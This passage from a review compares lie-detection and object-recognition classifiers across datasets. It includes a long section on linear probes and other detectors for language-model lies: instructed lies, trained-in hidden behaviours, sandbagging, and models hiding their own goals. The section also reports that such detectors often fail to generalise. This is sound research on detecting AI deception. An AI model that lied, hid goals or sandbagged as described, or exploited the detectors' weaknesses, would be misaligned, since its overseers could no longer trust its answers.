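An accuracy near 50% measured on n clips has a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 4.8 points for 108 clips. The 2.4-point asymmetry is half that. Averaging over several models makes the estimate only somewhat more precise, because they were all tested on the same courtroom clips.

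Choosing the best of many models does not explain the 69.16% if every clip is an independent trial. That score corresponds to 74 correct answers out of 107 (one clip apparently dropped out) and is four standard errors above chance. The best of seven models guessing at random would score about 57% on average, and the best of fifty about 61%.

But the clips are not independent. In the 110 courtroom clips that Camara and colleagues kept, 51 people appear, and one of them appears in 21 clips. Suppose a model gives the same answer to all clips of one person, and that person always lies or always tells the truth. The model is then right or wrong about whole people. If person i has nᵢ clips, the effective number of trials is

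(Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ².

The published mean of 2.2 clips per person and standard deviation of 3.5 give about 14 effective trials, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. Real models will fall between 14 and 107 effective trials. Near 14, one score of 69% among many is unremarkable.

The sex imbalance could have the same effect. A model that happens to label high voices deceptive would score about 70% on the courtroom clips, and one that labels low voices deceptive would score about 30%. Training on MU3D favors neither rule, but a model that has learned little about lying may respond to pitch anyway. The model that scored 69.16% uses audio, and separate accuracies for men and women would show whether it followed such a rule. The other six models scored much closer to 50%, so most of them probably did not.

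The reversed asymmetry is therefore not well established. The average difference is too small to distinguish from zero, about half of it comes from one model, and it changes direction when transfer is measured against the target's own model. There is stronger evidence that transfer was poor in both directions.

### Game show and courtroom

Camara and colleagues had already tested transfer in both directions between the courtroom clips and 93 rounds of Box of Lies. They trained SlowFast, a video network, on the footage without sound and gave each round one label. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

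| | Tested on courtroom | Tested on game show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on courtroom | 68.64 | 44.09 |
| Trained on game show | 58.64 | 55.92 |

The network trained on the game show did better in the courtroom than on the game show. Camara and colleagues note that the courtroom may be an easier test, though they also conclude that low-stakes lies are acceptable training data for detecting high-stakes ones. The game-show network falls 10.0 points below the courtroom's own model (a relative score of 0.85), while the courtroom network falls 11.8 points below the game show's own model (0.79), so target difficulty does not fully explain the asymmetry in this experiment. Transfer from game show to courtroom is better on every measure, but only slightly on two of them.

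The courtroom network's score of 44.09% on Box of Lies is below chance, and it may have scored so low because it relied on the speaker's sex. Among the 110 courtroom clips, answering "lie" for women and "truth" for men would be right 70.0% of the time, close to the network's 68.64%. In Box of Lies, the men lie more often than the women. By Camara and colleagues' counts, the same rule would be right for 40 of the 93 rounds, or 43.0%, close to the network's score. The rule would therefore produce similar results on both datasets without detecting lies, though this does not prove that the network used it.

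The game-show network cannot have learned the opposite rule, because that rule would have scored 30% in the courtroom and the network scored 58.64%. Its score may reflect some real transfer, but it is less than two standard errors above chance, even if every clip is treated as independent.

Combining the two training sets lowered accuracy in the courtroom from 68.64% to 56.82% and raised it on the game show from 55.92% to 62.87%. The courtroom loss would be expected if the added game-show clips weakened a link between sex and lying. The game-show gain has no similar explanation, but it may be due to chance, since there were 93 rounds and 34 of them featured the same person.

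### Newer models and larger datasets

In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multimodal language model to generate a description of the visual and audio input before classifying the speaker as lying or truthful. They trained it on two datasets at a time and tested it on a third. The table compares these accuracies with the same system's in-domain scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Without target training | Target's own model | Gap |
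|---|---|---|---|---|
| MU3D and Bag of Lies | DOLOS | 63.46 | 73.23 | 9.77 |
| DOLOS and MU3D | Bag of Lies | 59.62 | 63.46 | 3.84 |
| DOLOS and Bag of Lies | MU3D | 57.24 | 61.25 | 4.01 |

The average without target training is 60.1%, compared with 53.4% and 53.7% for two older systems in the same tests. Transfer has improved, but by less than the in-domain scores might suggest. The raw scores again favour laboratory training, since the two laboratory sets together transfer best. However, they are also tested on the easiest target, where the gap to the target's own model is largest.

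The 59.62% on Bag of Lies is weaker than it looks. By the formula used for the FEEL results, its F1 of 72.00 implies that 52% of the test clips belonged to the scored class and were labelled correctly. Since the full dataset is split evenly between the two classes, the test must have used a subset with slightly more of that class. The model must also have assigned about nine in ten clips to it.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from four national versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a show in which three people claim the same identity and two of them are lying. They trained on clips from each country and tested on clips from the others. Accuracy averaged 57.69%, which they describe as strong generalisation. But two thirds of the clips are lies, so always answering "lie" would score 66.7%. Every score in their table is lower, including those from training and testing in the same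 country, which average 62.58%.

DecepGPT's highest accuracy, 87.82%, is on the courtroom clips. Huang and colleagues present this result as evidence of generalisation but do not say that they left courtroom clips out of training, so it cannot be counted as a transfer score.

A contest run by Zhu and colleagues better shows what other teams can do without training on the target data. Eighteen teams entered systems trained on the courtroom, laboratory and Box of Lies data. The winning system finished with an accuracy of 71.35% and an F1 of 63.9. It turned measurements of facial movement into written descriptions and had a language model interpret them. The next two systems had accuracies of 57.62% and 57.22%, but their F1 scores were only 7.69 and 11.31 because they almost always gave the same answer. Their correct answers for the rarely chosen class made up 1.8% and 2.7% of the clips, so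 they can have beaten a constant guess by at most those amounts.

*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents InfoCon, the largest training set so far, with 29,480 clips from 15 films and 151 games of Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. Language-model agents used the scripts and the players' true roles to label each clip with one of six strategies, such as full disclosure, evasion or fabrication. Bian and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-Omni on InfoCon and tested it on all 121 courtroom clips.

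| Training | Any courtroom training? | Courtroom accuracy | Correct clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | No | 52.89% | 64 |
| InfoCon | No | 61.98% | 75 |
| Courtroom clips | Yes | 63.64% | 77 |
| InfoCon, then courtroom clips | Yes | 68.60% | 83 |

Training on films and games brought the model within two clips of one trained on the courtroom clips. This is the best evidence here that acted and playful lies can help with real ones, and the comparison is fairer than Guo and colleagues' because all four rows use the same model. But the model trained on courtroom clips is a weak baseline because it had so few to learn from. The rule based on sex would get 82 clips right, more than any version except the last.

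InfoCon training also raises the number of correctly classified clips by only 11. That gain would pass the usual 5% significance test only if there were no more than about 31 clips that one model classified correctly and the other did not, and Bian and colleagues do not report that number. They did not train on courtroom clips and test on films or games, so the experiment provides no evidence of asymmetry.

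### When the source of a statement passes for a lie

In Real-life Trial, a clip's label may also be linked to its source. Some clips come from court testimony, others from Innocence Project statements and television programmes about crime. If exonerated people appear mostly in one kind of recording, a classifier could predict the label from differences in camera and sound. No experiment has measured this effect in the courtroom clips, but one on fake product reviews has measured a similar effect.

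Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, started from how researchers usually collect fake-review data, which is to take genuine reviews from a shopping or travel site and pay people on a crowdsourcing platform to write fake ones. The two classes then differ in origin as well as honesty, and often in product ownership too, because the paid writers have never used the product.

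To separate these differences, Soldner and colleagues recruited 1,169 people through Prolific. Smartphone owners wrote honest or deceptive reviews of the phones they liked most and least. The deceptive reviews gave the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants reviewed phones they did not own. The team then collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers and matched them by phone and rating as far as possible, for a total of 4,168 reviews. They trained the same type of classifier on different pairings, with equal class sizes, and measured accuracy by cross-validation.

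| Deceptive reviews | Honest reviews | What differs | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, owners | Prolific, owners | Honesty | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Prolific, non-owners | Prolific, owners | Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Prolific, owners | Amazon, owners | Honesty and origin | 86.9% | 84.4% |

When the fake and honest reviews also came from different sources, the classifier scored 27 points higher on positive reviews and 15 points higher on negative ones. It separated honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon ones about as well as it separated fake Prolific reviews from honest Amazon ones. Most of its apparent skill at detecting lies therefore came from recognising Amazon reviews. This happened even though the team had removed features that never varied within a class, to exclude words specific to one website. Prolific writers used "smartphone"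 and "camera" more often, while Amazon customers used more words about other people, perhaps because they also discussed delivery and customer service.

Some of the verified Amazon reviews may be fake, since sellers can get around verification. That could hide part of the effect of honesty in the mixed comparison, but it would not explain how the classifier distinguished the two platforms.

Soldner and colleagues did not test transfer, but they expect classifiers trained on data from mixed sources to do poorly on data collected differently. Loconte and colleagues' analysis of text classifiers fits this concern. After adjusting for other features of the studies, they predict an accuracy of 96.5% for data from mixed sources, although only six reports used such data. Testing on a different dataset lowers the predicted accuracy by only 4.7 points, from 81.1% to 76.4%, but this figure compares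 different studies and does not measure how much accuracy any one classifier would lose. A new test set can also contain the same shortcut as the training data. The most reused collection in the field, which appears in 74 of the 289 reports, pairs genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fake ones from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. A classifier trained on it would still benefit from the shortcut on any other dataset built the same way.

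## Lies told by language models, on instruction and without it

Lying is easier to study in language models, the programs behind chatbots, than in defendants, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with and without a reason to lie, and record its internal activity as it answers. Detectors trained on these recordings often separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly, as long as the new lies resemble those in the training data.

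### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these activations.

1. They collect answers labelled as lies and answers labelled as honest.
2. They run each answer through the model and record the activations at one layer, for example at the last token. Call this list h. It usually has thousands of entries.
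3. They fit a list of weights w, one for each entry, and a constant b, so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers. This is logistic regression.
4. They record the activations on new text, calculate p with the same w and b, and call the answer a lie if p is above a chosen threshold. Many probes average their scores over all the tokens of an answer.

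The language model does not change. Because w · h is a weighted sum, the probe measures how far the activations extend along one fixed direction. It works in a new setting only if lying in that setting shifts the activations in roughly the same direction.

Most studies score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in the chest X-ray study. With 10 lies and 10 honest answers, there are 100 ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. If the probe scores the lie higher in 90 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

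AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold, so it can be high for a detector that would fail in use. For example, a probe may rank answers well in a new setting even though nearly all of their scores fall on the same side of its old threshold. Balanced accuracy reveals this problem because it depends on the threshold.

### Why researchers tell models to lie

Most of the lies used to train classifiers come from models told to lie, because models seldom lie about simple facts otherwise. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used only social pressure on a small model, and the model gave in on one of 27 facts it knew. With an instruction to lie, researchers can produce as many lies as they want. The instruction also supplies the labels, since an answer counts as a lie if the model was told to lie.

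To study uninstructed lies, researchers can give a model a role in which it has a reason to lie, such as a company spokesperson with bad news to hide or a trader who has acted on an insider tip. Such scenarios are a form of constrained elicitation, like the mock job interviews in emotion research. Researchers can also train a model to keep a secret and then ask about it. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026) that nobody has real examples of the lies that may matter most, which are those told by highly capable models to hide their own goals.

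A model's activations at any token reflect the text before it, including an instruction to lie. A probe trained on instructed lies could therefore separate them from honest responses by detecting the instruction rather than the lying itself. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that such probes may partly detect the instruction.

### Transfer across subject matter

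Nyoma tested transfer between subjects on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered 12 questions each on geography, science and history, once honestly and once in a fiction game that called for a false answer. Nyoma trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects.

However, all the lies used the same game template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. As Nyoma cautions, the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A probe that did this would work as well on chemical symbols as on capital cities, so testing it on a new subject cannot show whether it detects lies or just the template.

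A second experiment changed the template too. It used 24 facts, three models from different families, and a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. Each average combines both directions, so it doesn't show whether transfer worked better in one direction. The prompts in both games also instructed the model to deceive.

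The length of the prompt may also matter. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones. The AUROC of one probe transferred from Qwen to another model, Phi-3, then fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, meaning the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. Nyoma could not tell whether the probe had relied on length or the filler had disturbed Phi-3.

### From instructed lies to other lies

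Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on falsehoods a model was told to produce and tested them on scenarios such as insider trading. In training, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model to be honest or deceptive, and the model then completed simple factual statements. The team reported that the probes caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies.

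Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe still transferred to a role-playing test, but the share of lies it caught there fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Kretschmar and colleagues later published a harder test dataset, Liars' Bench (2025), which includes both instructed lies and lies that researchers trained into models. In many settings, they found balanced accuracy near chance both for this kind of probe and for a detector that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions.

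Wrong labels may explain some of that failure. In one part of Liars' Bench, models answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly in a harmless context. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's examples. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the examples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If all the disputed examples were mislabeled, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (66 + 87) / 2 = 76.5%.

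Cooney and colleagues then compared instructed lies with trained-in ones. For the instructed lies, they paired trivia questions that a model could answer with 64 system prompts encouraging lying and 64 encouraging honesty. For the trained-in lies, they made 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some of these, for example, assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The team trained separate detectors for each model, always on instructed lies. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. The last column comes from a control in which an ordinary model hid the user's gender because a system prompt told it to.

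| Detector | Instructed trivia lies | Trained-in lies | Instructed gender lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.68) |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.90–0.93) |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) | 0.51 (0.65–0.70) |

In the first two columns, detectors trained on instructed lies do badly on trained-in ones, but only the second detector's results point to the model's training as the cause. That detector still worked when the gender lie was instructed and lost accuracy on the trained-in lies. The first and third did just as badly when the gender lie was instructed, so the move from trivia to a secret about the user was enough to make them fail. A change of subject can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when the template also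 changes.

On trained-in lies, the first detector could still rank answers to some extent (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer fell between the two classes (balanced accuracy 0.52).

More training data of the same kind does not seem to help probes detect other types of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. Scores on other types held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined slightly, while scores on the trained type kept rising. For facial expressions, classifiers trained on larger datasets did transfer better, but those datasets also differed in setting.

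### Tests in both directions

Goldowsky-Dill's and Cooney's teams trained classifiers on instructed lies and tested them on other lies, but never did the reverse. Their results show that transfer failed in one direction, which is not evidence of an asymmetry without a test in the other. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) trains a probe on each of several kinds of lie and tests it on the rest, but its main measure of transfer averages all the pairs, which hides any difference between directions.

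Luikham (2026) made the comparison directly in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the uninstructed set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction, and a second language model judged whether the response was deceptive. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the probes, averaged over three runs.

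| | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Trained on uninstructed lies | 0.980 | 0.934 |

The directions compare as follows.

| Measure | Instructed to uninstructed | Uninstructed to instructed | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross score | 0.893 | 0.980 | Uninstructed to instructed |
| Drop from the source's in-domain score | 0.107 | −0.046 | Uninstructed to instructed |
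| Gap to the target's own model | 0.041 | 0.020 | Uninstructed to instructed |
| Relative transfer score | 0.956 | 0.980 | Uninstructed to instructed |

Training on uninstructed lies transfers better on all four measures, but most of the raw difference arises because the instructed set is easier. The two gaps differ by only 0.021, and the score for instructed-to-uninstructed transfer varied by that much either side of its average across runs. The difference is clearer in AUROC, where the probe trained on instructed lies scores 0.063 below a probe trained on the target set (0.918 against 0.981), and the one trained on uninstructed lies scores 0.001 below (0.999 against 1.000).

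The asymmetry is probably larger than it looks, because the 0.893 for transfer from instructed to uninstructed lies is the best result among the probes Luikham tried at different tokens. That probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the answer.

The asymmetry is much larger for classifiers that also identify the type of lie. The next table shows the share of each class that they labeled correctly.

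| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Uninstructed | Uninstructed | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed | Uninstructed | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

Averaged over the three classes, the relative transfer score is 0.95 from uninstructed to instructed lies and 0.59 in the other direction. The classifier trained on instructed lies labels almost every honest answer correctly but misses most uninstructed lies. It may have been fitted to a stronger signal than uninstructed lies produce.

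Luikham offers two explanations. Uninstructed lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed lies. Or the judge's labels, which are noisier than labels taken from the instructions, may have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting.

The difference between the prompts is another possible explanation. The prompt alone reveals the label in the instructed set but hardly does in the uninstructed set, where a probe trained and tested on the last token of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. A probe trained on uninstructed lies therefore cannot easily rely on the prompt. Still, the probe trained on instructed lies cannot have relied on the wording of the instruction alone, because it detected most lies told without any instruction, even though it was trained on activations recorded before the model had begun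 to answer.

The two kinds of lie are also partly similar inside the model. Luikham calculated the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest answers in each set, using the answer tokens, and then the cosine between the two resulting directions. It was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Even at a cosine of 0.52, the two directions have less than half in common, since 0.52² is only 0.27.

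Luikham also calculated directions from the last token of the prompt, where those for instructed and uninstructed lies were nearly orthogonal (cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission). Adding these directions to the activations while the model writes can make it more deceptive. On the uninstructed prompts, the direction from instructed lies raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the one from uninstructed lies raised it to 46. This fits the idea that instructed lies produce a stronger signal. But for omission, the uninstructed direction had the larger effect (88, against 76 for the instructed one).

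These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote. The labels also mean different things, since an instructed answer counts as a lie because of its prompt and an uninstructed one because of its content. The judge agreed with a human rater on only 82% to 85% of a sample of 120 answers. A probe trained on neither set, such as one trained on plain true and false statements, would show how much easier the instructed set is.

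In other two-way tests, transfer failed in both directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of true and false statement. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken view, and probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on the five types. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. Reversing its answers would give about 0.72, so the probe had found a real signal, but one that was reversed in the new setting.

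Such reversals are common. After taking part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the research group EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on a large collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one other.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, training on all the settings together gave high scores on all of them. A single direction can therefore fit many kinds of lie at once, but this result provides little evidence about whether the same direction would work on a kind left out of training.

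### Text the model did not write

Researchers train many probes on answers written by people or other models, which the subject model only reads. They call this text off-policy and the model's own answers on-policy. Reading a lie may not produce the same activations as telling one, so probes trained on off-policy text could fail on the model's own lies for that reason alone.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on replies a model had written itself and tested them on replies by another author, then did the reverse. They started from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply by another author, and then had Llama models write their own pairs. About seven in ten of the models' deceptive replies required an instruction to deceive, which the model saw only while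 writing. The team set each probe's threshold to catch a fixed share of lies and measured how many truthful replies it wrongly flagged.

Probes had the fewest false alarms when trained and tested on other authors' text, and the most when trained on other authors' text and tested on the model's own. In the latter case, with thresholds set to catch nearly all lies, probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Training on the model's own text and testing on other authors' text worked better for this model. For the 70-billion-parameter model it was almost as bad as the reverse, so the asymmetry nearly disappeared.

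Part of the asymmetry may come from how the probes were trained. The probes trained on other authors' text rescaled each activation separately, while those trained on the model's own text divided all activations by one number. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the second method because it preserves the geometry of the activations when the training and test data differ. The direction of transfer that did worse therefore appears to have used the less suitable scaling. Repeating the comparison with both sets of probes trained the same way would show how much this matters.

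The same team also trained probes on two other datasets and tested them on DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples of models under pressure to deceive, and the other dataset has 612 simple statements, half of them false. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, probes trained on DolusChat flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies in all but the smallest models. Probes trained on MASK flagged more than 30% for the Qwen models, but fewer for Llama. If one reply in twenty is a lie, a false-alarm rate of 3% means that about 61% of flagged replies are lies. At a rate of 30%, about 14% are. The team did not test transfer from DolusChat to the other datasets, so this result also covers only one direction, and the smaller training sets may account for some of the loss.

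A detector can also learn who wrote the text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its detectors used embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) instead of the model's activations. They caught 89% of deceptive texts when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when one model had written both the honest and the deceptive texts. The detectors could also tell one model's honest answers from another's. Similarly, the fake-review classifier had mostly learned to recognise Amazon customers.

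However, training on a model's own lies does not solve the transfer problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families in 12 settings, most of them on-policy. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

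Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between lies predicted a detector's transfer better than their own categories of lie did. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it lacked an ability worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-playing. The detectors were models fine-tuned to answer a question, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer for probes that read activations.

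### What counts as a lie

The studies disagree on what a lie is, so moving from one dataset to another can involve concept shift. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. EleutherAI points out that the traditional definition also requires an intention to make someone believe it. In one Liars' Bench example, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This is a lie by the first definition but not by the second, because nobody is misled.

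Researchers cannot observe intent, so they test for belief. They usually ask the model a question several times in a neutral context and then again under pressure. If the model answers consistently at first and then changes its answer under pressure, they count the new answer as a lie. But a model playing a spokesperson may answer as the character would, without treating the statement as its own. A model may also change its answer at random. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their first labels using all the available evidence, about 25% of the labels changed.

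Trained-in lies raise the same problem, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might just be repeating a phrase. Cooney and colleagues tested for belief indirectly by asking the models that hid the user's gender to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender, and to do other tasks in which gender mattered. The models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%, compared with 49% for the version in Liars' Bench that assumed a male user.

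A detector can even score well when the reply contains no evidence of a lie. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all of them with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Language models acting as judges still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they had learned many of the same facts as Gemma. That overlap would not help them detect a lie about something only the suspect model has information about, such as its own goals.

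Any test of belief also limits which lies researchers can study. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, they need evidence of the belief, which Cooney and colleagues looked for in the model's written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies, far above the other detectors. But the team had already discarded answers whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief, so the test excluded lies that leave no such trace.

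## Everyday objects in curated photographs, ordinary scenes and drawings

Labels for everyday objects are easier to check than labels for lies or emotions, because anyone can see whether a photograph shows a kettle. Object recognition also has far more data and trained classifiers than the other subjects, so researchers can compare hundreds of classifiers at once. Most of this work starts from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

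In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of several popular photo collections and tested them on the others. Accuracy usually fell, even though the collections showed the same kinds of object, such as cars and people. Researchers call this problem dataset bias.

### A new test set made the same way

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much accuracy falls when the setting stays the same. They repeated, as closely as they could, the process that had produced ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions, and selected 10,000. Existing classifiers, without retraining, were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the old test set. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

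Sampling error explains at most about one point of the drop. Researchers had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers on the old test images, but this does not seem to explain the rest. Tuning should have made the newest classifiers lose the most, since they came after the most tuning, and they lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early network, fell by 12.5 points and the best classifier by 10.7, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest images in their pool, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

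Small differences in how people filter photographs can therefore change accuracy by more than ten points, which is at least as large as several of the asymmetries reported for faces and lies.

### Random backgrounds and angles

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a much harder test, by randomizing backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Crowdworkers photographed the objects, following instructions in a mobile app for placing each one. According to *Contemplating Realworld Object Classification*, the dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Classifiers' accuracy was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. Some labels may be wrong, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a re-analysis that allowed for this and still found a substantial drop.

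ObjectNet is hard to classify as either laboratory or real-world data. The researchers controlled the conditions, as in a laboratory, but used that control to vary them. A photographer would seldom choose to show a chair on its side, so the images may be less typical of daily life than those in ImageNet.

The dataset's licence forbids training on its images, which keeps the test fair but prevents anyone from measuring transfer in the other direction, to ImageNet. A classifier trained on randomly placed objects might do well on ImageNet, or it might do badly because it had not learned where objects usually appear.

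### Accuracy on one line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for a general relation between a classifier's score in its own setting and its score elsewhere. They trained many different classifiers on one source, tested each on both the source and a target, and plotted each classifier as a point, with its source score on the horizontal axis and its target score on the vertical axis.

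Across more than 3,000 trained models, the points for most pairs of datasets lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variance among 219 ImageNet models tested on Recht and colleagues' new images, and 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models tested on images from later years. Older methods, such as comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, fell on the same line as deep networks. Networks trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, scored lower on both tests but also stayed on the line.

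The points form the straightest line on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. In Recht and colleagues' results, a line through the raw scores of AlexNet and the best classifier predicts that the oldest method they tested would score 21.1% on the new images. A line through the same two classifiers' scores on the probit scale predicts 25.3%, which is closer to the actual score of 24.1%.

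Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round cloud with standard deviation σ around the point yμ. A linear classifier with weights θ has a probit accuracy of

θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖).

In the new setting, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives a new probit accuracy of

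(α/γ) × θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖) + (β/γ) × θ · Δ / (σ‖θ‖).

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy in the source would have about 82% in the target.

This argument works only if θ does not depend on Δ. That holds for classifiers trained on the source, but not for those trained on the target, which would learn to use Δ. Even in this simple model, the line therefore describes only transfer from source to target.

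### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. If a classifier f has accuracy acc₁ on the standard test and acc₂ on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − b(acc₁(f)),

where b is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy. A positive value means that the classifier does better on the shifted test than its standard score would suggest.

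Recht and colleagues fitted the line b(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentage points, to relate accuracy on the original ImageNet test images to accuracy on a new test set. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original images, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones. It scored 67.0%, which gives an effective robustness of 0.3 points.

| Classifier | Old test set | Predicted on new | Observed on new | Effective robustness |
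|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (before deep networks) | 35.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | +5.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet (best on the old test set) | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.4 |

The line on the raw scale is too low at the oldest method's end, which is the only reason that method appears to be the most robust. The probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet gives it an effective robustness of −1.2. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their lines on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale.

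Effective robustness can reverse a ranking based on raw scores. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher after the shift, but the score predicted by Recht and colleagues' line is 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. The first therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7.

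A classifier can have high effective robustness without being useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On slightly different frames of the same video, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network trained normally. Their effective robustness was high because their standard accuracy had fallen even further.

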